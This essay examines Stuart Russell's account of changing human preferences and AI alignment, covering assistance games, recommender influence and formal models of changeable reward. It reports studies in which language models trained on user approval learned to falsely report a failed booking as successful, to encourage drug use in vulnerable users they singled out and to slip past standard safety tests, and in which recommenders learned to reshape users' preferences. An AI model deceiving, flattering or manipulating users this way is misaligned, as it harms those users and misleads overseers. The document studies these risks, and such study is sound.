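# Stuart Russell on changing human preferences and AI alignment

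## What Russell means by preferences and how they change

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He is a leading advocate of one approach to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which have to find out what those preferences are. But preferences change, partly because of machines, so his proposal needs an account of what preferences are and how they can change.

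Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets his proposal against what he calls the standard model of AI: people build an optimising machine, put an objective into it and let it run. Control theory, economics and statistics work in much the same way. The arrangement was tolerable while machines were weak, because someone who had put in the wrong objective could usually switch the machine off and try again. A more capable machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively. It also does better at almost any objective if it stays switched on, gathers resources and, where that helps, deceives the people who might interfere. Russell sees an early case in social-media algorithms that maximise clicks, since changing the user can pay better than pleasing the user. He thinks people have little chance of writing down a complete and correct objective for a machine at large in the world, so he proposes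 three principles instead:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

These principles are guidance for designers, not laws for a machine to obey. The second, that the machine is uncertain about what people prefer, matters most for safety. When a person reaches for the off switch, an uncertain machine learns that it was probably about to do something the person would dislike, which gives it a reason to let the person stop it, whereas a machine that is certain of its objective learns nothing. The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. Russell doubts that it means anything to say a person has a preference that would make no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical.

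### Rankings of whole futures

By "preferences", Russell means a person's ranking of all possible futures, which covers everything they care about, including other people and the distant future. This is much broader than the everyday sense of a taste, such as preferring tea to coffee. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead, in enough detail to amount to living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. Making such comparisons across all possible futures would produce your ranking. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each.

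So a choice is only evidence of a preference. Russell imagines Alice, who is about to leave school. Her careers adviser offers her "librarian" or "coal miner", and she hesitates because she does not know how she would take to coal dust, cannot work out how to make the best of either career, and is not sure the local mine will stay open. She may still prefer one life to the other once both are described in full.

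Many shifts of taste are therefore not changes of preference in this sense. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and none at midnight can rank whole futures the same way at both times, because the ranking already includes the timing. A preference changes only if the order of the films changes. Russell says there is a fact about which film you would choose, "based on who you are now", so the ranking is tied to a particular time. He grants that the notion is an idealisation and that people must acquire most of their preferences after birth. He sets this difficulty aside while he builds the basic theory and returns to it two chapters later.

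### The paperclip game

The basic theory is the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. A reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step, represents the person's preferences.

In Russell's first example, a human, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie, make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth between $0 and $1 to Harriet, and a staple is worth $1 minus that amount. Robbie begins by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and Harriet's values determine the score for both of them.

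Suppose Harriet simply makes whichever item she likes better. If she makes two paperclips, Robbie can infer that a paperclip is worth between 50 cents and $1 to her. The average of the possible values is 75 cents, so his best move is to make 90 paperclips, with an expected value of $67.50, compared with $50 for the mixed batch and $22.50 for the staples.

Harriet can do better than this by allowing for Robbie's reaction. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, for a total of 51 dollars whatever her values are. If she makes two paperclips, Robbie makes 90 more, and the 92 paperclips are worth more than 51 dollars only if each is worth more than about 55.4 cents. So if Harriet values paperclips at 52 cents, she should make one of each, although she would have made two paperclips if she were working alone. By symmetry, the lower boundary is 44.6 cents. With these boundaries, neither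 player gains by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Harriet's first move now signals to Robbie what she wants. Robbie never learns her exact value, but learns enough to serve her practically as well as if it had.

A variation that is not Russell's shows what the game assumes. Harriet makes her two paperclips, and Robbie draws the first inference, that a paperclip is worth 75 cents to her on average. Then, before Robbie starts work, the value of a paperclip to Harriet falls to 25 cents.

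| Robbie makes | Worth if a paperclip is worth 75 cents | Worth if a paperclip is worth 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 67.50 dollars | 22.50 dollars |
| 50 of each | 50 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 90 staples | 22.50 dollars | 67.50 dollars |

Robbie makes the paperclips, and Harriet ends up 45 dollars worse off than she would have been with staples. Robbie's inference about what she valued when she made her move was sound, but the basic game assumes that her values are the same when the goods arrive. It uses one number both to explain her choice and to score Robbie's.

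Russell considers a Harriet who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. A Robbie that is looking for a single number can never learn this, so Russell proposes giving such machines a much wider range of hypotheses. That works for the weekend case because the weekly pattern is a stable fact about Harriet. It would help less with a lasting change caused by some event. A better-equipped Robbie might predict the fall to 25 cents, but the prediction would not settle whether to serve the earlier value or the later one.

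### Finding out what one wants, and coming to want something else

Russell distinguishes preference update, which is learning more about preferences one already has, from preference change, which is coming to have different ones. The two can look identical to an outside observer.

Russell's example of uncertainty about one's own preferences is the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tried one when he wrote the book, and did not know whether he would like it. He treats this as ignorance of an existing fact. Tasting the fruit would settle the matter, and comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters might give a good clue. A robot could even know before Harriet, his hypothetical human, if it detected that she had a genetic disposition to despise the flavour. People can also be confidently wrong. In another example,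 Harriet avoids durian for years until someone slips a piece into her fruit salad and she loves it. Uncertainty can also come from limited powers of calculation. A Go player may see two board positions in full and still not know which to prefer, because the consequences are too hard to work out. In all these cases, the person learns more about her preferences without changing them.

Russell's extreme examples of preference change are drugs and brain surgery. Brain surgery could give a person new priorities without giving her evidence about her old ones.

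After writing the chapter, Russell discovered that the philosopher L. A. Paul had already used the durian for the same purpose, in *Transformative Experience* (2014). By Russell's account, Paul thinks that uncertainty about one's own preferences is fatal to decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew disagrees in "Transformative experience and decision theory" (2015). Russell argues for neither side and notes only that neither philosopher refers to earlier work by John Harsanyi and by Richard Cyert and Morris de Groot. That work relies on what Russell, in another note, calls a trick. It treats someone who is unsure what she likes as sure that she likes likeable things but unsure which things are likeable. Formally, this is ordinary uncertainty about the world, which decision theory handles by averaging over the possible outcomes. In an invented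 example, if a diner thinks the durian is equally likely to bring pleasure worth 10 or disgust worth minus 4, its expected value is 3, and she should try it.

Becoming a parent, a stock case in the debate over transformative experience, is harder to classify. Part of it resembles the durian case, because a new parent finds out how she copes with broken nights and whether she enjoys the company of a small child. But she may also come to rank futures in which this particular child does well above futures she used to put first. Calling that an update too, by saying that she always preferred to put her child first if she ever had one, would leave nothing that counts as a change in preferences. The same argument would apply to the drug, since one could say that anybody always preferred, conditional on taking it, whatever they would want afterwards.

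The two films do not settle the question either. A film vivid enough to convey what parenthood is like might give the viewer a parent's outlook, so she would be judging with preferences that had already changed. Averaging does not help as it did with the fruit. Suppose that before having a child she rates life with one at 40 and life without one at 60, and that afterwards she rates them at 90 and 20. She can estimate how likely this shift is, but that does not settle which pair of ratings to use. Russell cites Paul's book twice, once on uncertainty about preferences and once, alongside Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, on preferences that differ over time. That seems right, since becoming a parent probably involves both. But it is awkward for a machine that learns from behaviour, because a new parent who stops booking holidays looks the same whether she has discovered what she already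 preferred or her preferences have changed.

### What the formal models cover

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) extends the assistance game to people who are still finding out what they want. It adapts a standard learning problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", and must discover by playing which one pays best. In the paper's version, the person asks for an arm and the robot decides which arm to pull. Only the person sees the payout, so the robot has to work out what the arms are worth from the requests alone.

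In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, robots that had the right model of how the person learns improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies that Chan and colleagues tested. Robots that wrongly assumed the person already knew the best arm did worse than no robot at all for every learning strategy but one. This can happen because a person who always requests the arm with the best rewards so far can settle too early on a mediocre one. If the robot always pulls the most requested arm, it reinforces the habit, and they never try the alternative. In a variant where the robot could pull arms on its own initiative, the trained robot first sampled the arms so that the person could see the rewards from each, then watched her choices, and then settled on the best arm.

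The study's introduction refers to preferences that "change with experience and time", but the mathematics covers only updates to the person's estimate of the payout rates. The model draws those rates once, at the start, and neither player can alter them. This is why the robot's early sampling counts as help without further argument. If pulling an arm could also make the person like that arm more, the same behaviour would be a way of shaping her preferences, and the model could not distinguish this from help. The "people" were also simple programmed strategies, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short restatement of his programme, Russell cites the study when discussing humans who do not know their own preferences, and lists changing preferences as a separate, open problem.

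Larger assistance games still assume that a person's goal is fixed. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant for a house-building task in the game Minecraft. The task has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, but each episode has one goal house that stays the same throughout. If a player knocks a block off a wall, the assistant can infer that the player always wanted a lower wall, but the model cannot represent a player who used to want a high wall and no longer does.

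### Where preferences come from

Russell calls the capacity of preferences to change through experience their plasticity, and he thinks it goes back to the beginning of life. People share a few biological preferences, and mostly avoid pain, hunger and thirst. Since these have stayed fairly constant, Russell reasons that other preferences must come from culture and family. He suggests that children do something like inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a machine infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. Children watch their parents and peers, infer what they must want, and then adopt those wants. Russell says robots should learn what people want without adopting those wants themselves. For example, a robot that watches him make coffee in the morning should learn that he wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

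Russell adds that absorbing preferences in this way would give cultures some independence from the brain's dopamine-based reward system, which is much the same everywhere and would otherwise push all societies towards the same tastes. He presents this as likely but offers no experiment, so it is best read as a conjecture. It does explain how people can hold preferences they never learned from bodily rewards. It also means that people partly copy their ranking of futures from others before they are in any position to object. The process continues in adult life through the media, governments, friends and employers, and it can go badly. Russell remarks that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out wanting what they came to want.

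Most preference changes happen to people without their choosing them. Russell asks why anyone would choose one. If Harriet prefers A to B and accepts an experience that she knows will make her prefer B to A, she will later choose B, the outcome she now wants less. Judged by her current preferences, the experience can only do harm. Ulysses was guarding against this kind of change when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Tasting the durian is different, because better information helps Harriet get what she already wants.

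The argument requires Harriet to know how her preferences will change, and it barely applies to a newborn, who has hardly any preferences to act against. It also seems to fail for a selfish man who would like to become generous, since he already prefers the future in which he has changed. But Russell observes that wanting one's preferences to change in a particular direction often amounts to having the new preference already. If so, the selfish man lacks only the ability to act on what he wants, and his case is not an example of rational preference change. An adult who knowingly takes on different preferences then seems either irrational or not really changed. Yet, as Russell says, plasticity seems fundamental to the whole enterprise, because without it nobody would get from an infant's preferences to an adult's.

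## How a machine could change what people want

Because people's preferences can be changed, a machine can satisfy people either by bringing about what they want or by changing them to want what it can easily provide. Russell's best-known example of a machine changing people comes from social media.

### The click-through argument

Social-media companies use algorithms to choose which posts each user sees. According to Russell, they typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item in the feed. The obvious way to do that is to show people what they already like. Russell thinks there is a better way:

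1. The algorithm earns its reward from clicks.
2. A predictable user brings in more clicks, because the algorithm can pick items that she is almost sure to click on.
3. What a user sees can change her preferences, and some changes make her more predictable. Russell thinks this is true of a move towards the political extremes. (He allows that there may be articles that only die-hard centrists click on, but finds them hard to imagine.)
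4. So an algorithm that maximises clicks over time will learn to show her items that change her.

This can happen simply because the algorithm finds, by trial and error, that certain sequences of posts lead to more clicks. Nobody at the company has to intend it, and the algorithm needs no concept of politics.

An invented example shows why the time span matters. Suppose that a feed of a user's current favourites earns five clicks a day, or 500 over 100 days. Another feed shows her angrier material for 20 days and earns only three clicks a day, but it changes her tastes so that she clicks seven times a day for the other 80 days, for a total of 620. An algorithm that counts only today's clicks will choose the favourites, while one that counts all 100 days will choose the angrier feed. If every best plan for an objective involves changing the user, as it does for the 100-day total, the objective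 creates an influence incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, reports that recommenders were traditionally short-sighted but that companies increasingly train them for long-term engagement.

Russell later argues more generally that a machine might set out to modify people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. That could include a machine built on his own first principle. Suppose that in the paperclip game Harriet values paperclips and staples at 50 cents each. Robbie's best move is to make 50 of each, worth $50 to her. If he could first persuade her to value paperclips at a dollar and staples at nothing, he could make 90 paperclips, worth $90 by her new values but only $45 by her old ones. If Robbie scores himself by whatever she values at the end, he should persuade her.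 Making him uncertain about her preferences does not solve this, because he gains by changing them even when he knows exactly what they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell compares the problem with the way culture and propaganda mould people to comply with existing power structures.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Russell's click-through argument lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he acknowledges that the algorithm had "a helping hand from some humans". The claim that feeds alter people's attitudes is separate from the claim that an algorithm has learned to alter people because doing so raises its reward. A feed could alter attitudes by accident, for instance by promoting popular posts that happen to be persuasive.

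For some time, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had used the algorithm beforehand and others had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and off separately.

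People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed, on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They also used X more. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Part of the lasting effect was therefore on which accounts people followed, which is different from a lasting change in the people themselves.

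Polarisation did not change in that study, but it did in an experiment reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, it moved such posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers equate these effects with three years or more of the long-run rise in American partisan animosity. They took their final survey the day after the experiment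 ended, so it is unclear how long the effects last.

Feeds can modestly alter political attitudes, but it is less clear that they alter preferences in Russell's sense. Someone who sees different news about the war may think worse of Ukraine's president without changing how they rank possible futures.

The claim that an algorithm has learned to change users to increase its reward has much weaker support. To establish it, researchers would have to show an algorithm giving up clicks now to make a user more profitable later, or compare it with a similar algorithm that ignores future reward. Neither experiment did this. X's algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions, but the change in opinions could be a by-product. Some of the results also fit badly with the mechanism Russell describes. X's algorithm did not make people more polarised, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political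 posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. Adding or removing hostile posts did not significantly change how much people used the site, although the small differences went in the direction Russell would expect. Carroll and colleagues, Russell among them, wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". That still seems to be true for social media, and the evidence that algorithms learn to manipulate users comes from simulations.

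Russell's political claims in the book therefore go well beyond the evidence. Experiments that last a few weeks do not refute him, because they could miss effects that build up over years or spread through parties and the press. But a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is far smaller than an effect that could end NATO. He has since softened his political claims, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism in many countries". He still states as fact that the algorithms learn to manipulate people, citing a magazine article he co-wrote.

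### Predicting shifts before they happen

Carroll and colleagues turned Russell's worry into a calculation that a company could, in principle, run before releasing a recommender. They represent a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers, which determine how much she values any item. These preferences change as she uses the system, depending on what it shows her. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network is trained to estimate a user's current preferences from her history in a way that predicts her next choice.

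To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user and use the network to generate her choice. They then add that choice to her history and repeat. They use many such runs to estimate how the recommender would change people's choices over time.

The researchers name some "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them, without trying to define a good change. These shifts serve as baselines. In one, which they call very crude, the user keeps her initial preferences. In the other, she develops the preferences she would have if the feed were random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then ask how much she would have valued the items she chose if she had held the baseline preferences instead. If she values the items only under her new preferences, the recommender may have changed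 her preferences to fit the items.

They tested this on simulated users, with these average scores:

| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their initial preferences | Value by the preferences a random feed would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

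The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences users ended up with, and worst when judged by either baseline. It shifted preferences that had started out elsewhere into one small region. When the researchers penalised departures from the safe shifts, the long-term recommender left users' preferences much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would certainly notice.

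The simulation does not show that real recommenders behave like this. Carroll and colleagues built in Russell's premise about predictable users by designing the simulated users to choose more predictably in certain regions, so that a recommender would benefit from moving them there. They showed that a learning system will exploit such an incentive if there is one. Their "preferences" also cover only momentary choices between items, which is much narrower than a ranking of whole futures. The forecasts had a worrying bias, too. When the researchers scored the unpenalised long-term recommender with their trained network instead of the simulated users' true responses, its total over the three measures rose from 6.33 to 8.91. The recommenders still ranked in the same order, but the worst one looked better than it was.

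The random-feed baseline also has a problem, because it would penalise a recommender that introduced someone to music she came to love. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can tailor what it writes to each user, which gives it more room for influence than a feed has. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training language models on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

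Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable, meaning they would reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues about their character and to encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

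Much of this is lying or flattery and does not change the user's preferences. Another setting comes closer to Russell's argument. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it. It influenced users first and was rewarded afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

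They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The closest evidence they cite from real people is a 2024 user study in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers. The study concerns beliefs about whether an answer is right rather than preferences, but it shows that a trained system can influence real evaluators.

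A machine that plays an assistance game has some protection against this problem, because it treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the user wants and so gains nothing by faking that evidence. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their models for the thumbs-up itself. The protection fails if the machine can change what the user wants and then count satisfying the new preference as success, as Robbie did with the paperclips.

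### Learning which influences people accept

Russell says that the simple response, forbidding machines to change anyone's preferences, is completely impossible. Every experience a person has modifies her preferences to some degree, and a useful machine modifies her experiences. Someone with a robot cook may lose interest in cooking or become fussier about food, even if the robot never mentions either.

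Russell suggests instead that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes may change what they want. He focuses on processes rather than particular changes because someone who wants a particular change often already has the new preference, like a selfish man who would like to be generous. In Russell's example, Harriet would like to want cake less, and a machine can help her eat less of it without changing her ranking of futures.

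The processes Russell has in mind include travelling widely, joining an intellectual community that explores many moral traditions, and spending time alone in serious thought. He calls them preference-neutral because one does not expect them to push one's preferences in any particular direction. Going through one is like running an experiment, in that you do not know the result in advance but expect to be better off for having done it. Russell points out that neutrality is not enough, since few people hope to improve their preferences by hitting themselves on the head. A machine that tossed a coin and then indoctrinated someone in one of two opposite creeds would also be neutral, so whether a process is acceptable must depend largely on whether the person approves of it.

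Russell contrasts this with nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in their book *Nudge*. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people are more likely to choose well, as when an employer sets up a pension scheme so that staff save more. If people keep saving after the employer removes the nudge, either their preferences have changed or their ability to act on them has, and Russell suspects a bit of both. He objects that each nudge relies on somebody's definition of a better life. He would prefer aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and let them judge for themselves.

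*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) offers a reasonable reply to this. Many nudges are meant to make people better off by their own judgment. Some help people get what they clearly wanted beforehand, and others help with self-control. Harriet and her cake would fit that description, so the disagreement with Russell is narrower than it looks. Sunstein grants that the criterion is somewhat ambiguous. It seems weakest when a nudge changes the preferences by which people later judge it, since they may then approve of the result only because the nudge worked.

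Russell also thinks that once people understand how preferences form, they will want to use that knowledge to improve one another. He mentions giving every high-school student a few months in at least two other cultures, and then bolder reforms that would raise the "coefficient of altruism", the weight each person gives to the welfare of others, and lower the coefficients for sadism, pride and envy. This approach is no longer preference-neutral, because somebody has chosen which preferences to encourage. Russell finds the idea tempting but says that engineering preferences on a global scale carries risks and calls for "extreme caution". He does not specify the risks, but one is that a machine serving billions of people would have an easier task if they envied each other less, so it could be hard to tell whether a change was a moral improvement or only helped the machine do its task.

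### Whether meta-preferences can do the job

A machine could change people's views about acceptable influence, just as it could change their other views. Suppose that Harriet does not want Robbie to use flattery on her. If Robbie follows the meta-preferences she ends up with, he can first persuade her to accept flattery and then flatter her with permission. The best reply is to judge every influence, including any influence on her meta-preferences, by the standards she held beforehand. Robbie then gains nothing by changing her mind about flattery, because he must still follow her earlier view. But this also stops her from revising that view for good reasons, unless Robbie can tell whether a change came from good reasons or from his own influence. It also does little for a child who grows up with such machines and has no earlier standards to appeal to.

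Russell acknowledges that people also disagree about which processes are neutral. Devout parents may expect months in other cultures to weaken their child's faith, so they would not consider the school exchange neutral. Russell can answer that machines should learn each person's own meta-preferences, so nobody needs an agreed list of neutral processes. That works for a personal assistant but not for a school system or a feed that serves millions, where people would have to settle the matter politically.

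A harder problem is that whether an experience is neutral depends on how well its effects can be predicted. Harriet may have no idea how a year abroad would change her. A machine with a good enough version of Carroll and colleagues' forecasting model could predict the change and choose her destination accordingly. The machine would then be using a trip that is neutral for Harriet to steer her preferences. Perhaps the best answer is to apply the test to the machine's choice, so that it should not recommend a trip because of the preferences she would bring home. Some researchers have proposed recommenders that cannot reason about such effects, but Carroll and colleagues note that even these can influence users in systematic and undesirable ways.

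Russell also expects the technology industry to face rules against designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior", much as drug companies must show that their products are safe. Such rules fit his view that influence is unavoidable, because they target consistent patterns and would not outlaw every effect on a user. They could be difficult to enforce. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to identify the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues had trained, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models scored no worse than before training. Extra safety training improved the scores without removing much of the harm. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. Williams and colleagues think that detecting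 such behaviour may require inspecting a model's responses to the kinds of conversation it trained on, which only the company that trained it can do.

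## Which preferences a machine should serve over time

For whole societies, Russell says machines should follow the current preferences of the people alive at the time. Many Roman values repel us, and our descendants may feel the same way about ours. If the Romans had built powerful machines and permanently fixed their preferences in them, the machines would still be serving those preferences, whatever people today thought of them. This is lock-in, which means holding a person or a society to the preferences of one moment so that later changes of mind have no effect.

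Russell defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, which creates a difficulty for this answer. Many people in 2019 cared about what would happen long after their deaths, and some presumably wanted their religion or language to flourish in 2099. A machine that tried to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible would seem to have a reason to enforce those wishes. In an endnote, Russell compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments. He thinks the people of 2099 may override the preferences of 2019 after suitable deliberation.

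The comparison is helpful, because a constitution that can be amended still constrains later generations somewhat. But a lot depends on what counts as suitable deliberation. If machines have spent eighty years choosing what people read, the people of 2099 could deliberate at length and still reach the conclusion that suited the machines. The rule also seems to offer little protection at the start, because a machine that serves current preferences has a reason to help today's parents if they want to fix their children's values in place.

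### One person at different times

Russell leaves open which of an individual's preferences a machine should serve when they change over time. In *If We Succeed*, he asks whether it should help "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H", where H is the human in a given year. He accepts the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, quoting Harsanyi's statement that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This rules out AI researchers deciding what people ought to want, but it does not help when a person's earlier and later wants conflict, since both are his own.

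Ulysses is the easy case, since almost everyone thinks his earlier request to be tied to the mast should override his wish to be freed once he hears the Sirens. Russell's other example, patients whose wishes change when they become seriously ill, is harder. A healthy woman might write that she would never want to live on a ventilator, then ask for one when she is gravely ill. Following her earlier wish, as in Ulysses' case, would mean letting her die against her stated current wishes. But illness can bring confusion or despair, so the later wish is not always the better guide.

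Preferences can conflict over a much shorter period, as in an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Russell discusses. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. Asked which trial to repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more. Kahneman distinguishes an experiencing self, who would be better off with the shorter trial, from a remembering self, who judges largely by the worst moment and the ending. Russell's test of watching two films of possible lives does not obviously settle which self to serve, because the viewer would also be choosing from memory.

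Russell sides with the earlier self in the case of Ulysses but with the later people in the case of 2099. He does not consistently favor earlier or later preferences, so the difference must lie in how the preferences changed. The Sirens bewitch Ulysses, while the people of 2099 are supposed to have thought things through. This fits Russell's idea of consulting people's meta-preferences, but the result depends on whose meta-preferences count. Ulysses foresaw the song and rejected its influence in advance. A Roman who foresaw the next two thousand years of moral change might have rejected that too, but few people today would think his objection should have prevailed.

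### Averaging over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew defends a version of Russell's third option, the average. Some philosophers, including L. A. Paul, argue that a person has no rational basis for making a decision that will change her self. Pettigrew replies that she can decide by taking a weighted average of the utilities, or numerical ratings, that her different selves assign to outcomes.

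The woman in the earlier example rates life with a child at 40 and life without one at 60, but she would rate life with a child at 90 once she had one. Assuming her ratings will not change if she stays childless, a childless life scores 60 however much weight her later self gets. If her later self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, life with a child scores 40(1 − w) + 90w, which is more than 60 if w is above 0.4. But perhaps the parent she might become should also have a say about the childless life, which that parent would rate at only 20. Life with a child then scores higher if w is above about 0.22. So she has to decide how much her future self counts and whether selves who may never exist count at all.

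*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes Pettigrew's theory as a significant step forward but raises two problems. If a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. It is also unclear whether the weights can be separated from the ratings, since her present ratings may already reflect how much she cares about her future self.

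The problem is worse if the machine can influence her. Suppose that w is 0.3. Life with a child then scores 55, and she should stay childless. If her assistant could make her more enthusiastic about parenthood, so that she would later rate it at 110 instead of 90, the score would rise to 61 and she should have a child. A machine that maximised the average would have an incentive to produce enthusiastic future selves, unless the weights depended on how those selves came about.

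### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to compare possible answers. It extends the Markov decision process, which describes a machine that acts over a series of steps. In the standard model, the world is in a state s at each step, the machine takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A single reward function, R(s, a, s′), scores every step.

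In the extended model, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything in her mind that affects how she evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probabilities of the next s and the next θ depend on the current s, the current θ and the machine's action, so the machine can change how the person will score its later actions. The model does not specify which θ should do the scoring. Over three steps, two of the options are:

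- **Real-time reward:** R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + R_θ₃(step 3), so that each step is scored by the person as she is at that step.
- **Initial reward:** R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₁(step 2) + R_θ₁(step 3), so that the person as she was at the start scores everything.

The paper's main example is Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the machine can show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos make him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and the videos at −100. Bob the believer scores doing nothing at −100 and the videos at 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

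| Who does the scoring | Do nothing every time | Show videos every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the machine loses 100 on the first video and gains 100 on each later one. Over two steps, doing nothing still earns more (20 versus 0), but over three or more steps the best plan is to turn Bob into a believer.

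A defender of real-time reward might say that the original Bob should have scored the first video much lower, since he knows where it leads. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his scores, and so on without end. Adding up the scores also assumes that different selves use the same scale. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, he scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but the machine gets a higher total by influencing him. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

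### Serving the person as he was

Initial reward protects the original Bob only because he starts with an outlook that most readers would want to protect. If he started as a believer, the best plan would be to keep showing him videos, and if he somehow stopped believing, the machine would turn him back into a believer. Updating the machine's model of his preferences from time to time might not help, because a Bob who had been kept a believer would ask for more videos.

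Initial reward can also lead a machine to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should motivate him and then keep him writing. But once Derek is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. The assistant goes on serving an ambition he no longer has, and would do so however low his score.

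One of the paper's arguments suggests that no formula based on these scores alone will always work. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she does not want to be nudged. Once she is energised, she is glad to have been nudged and wants the trainer to do it even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same of Diana, yet a rule based only on the scores must treat them the same way.

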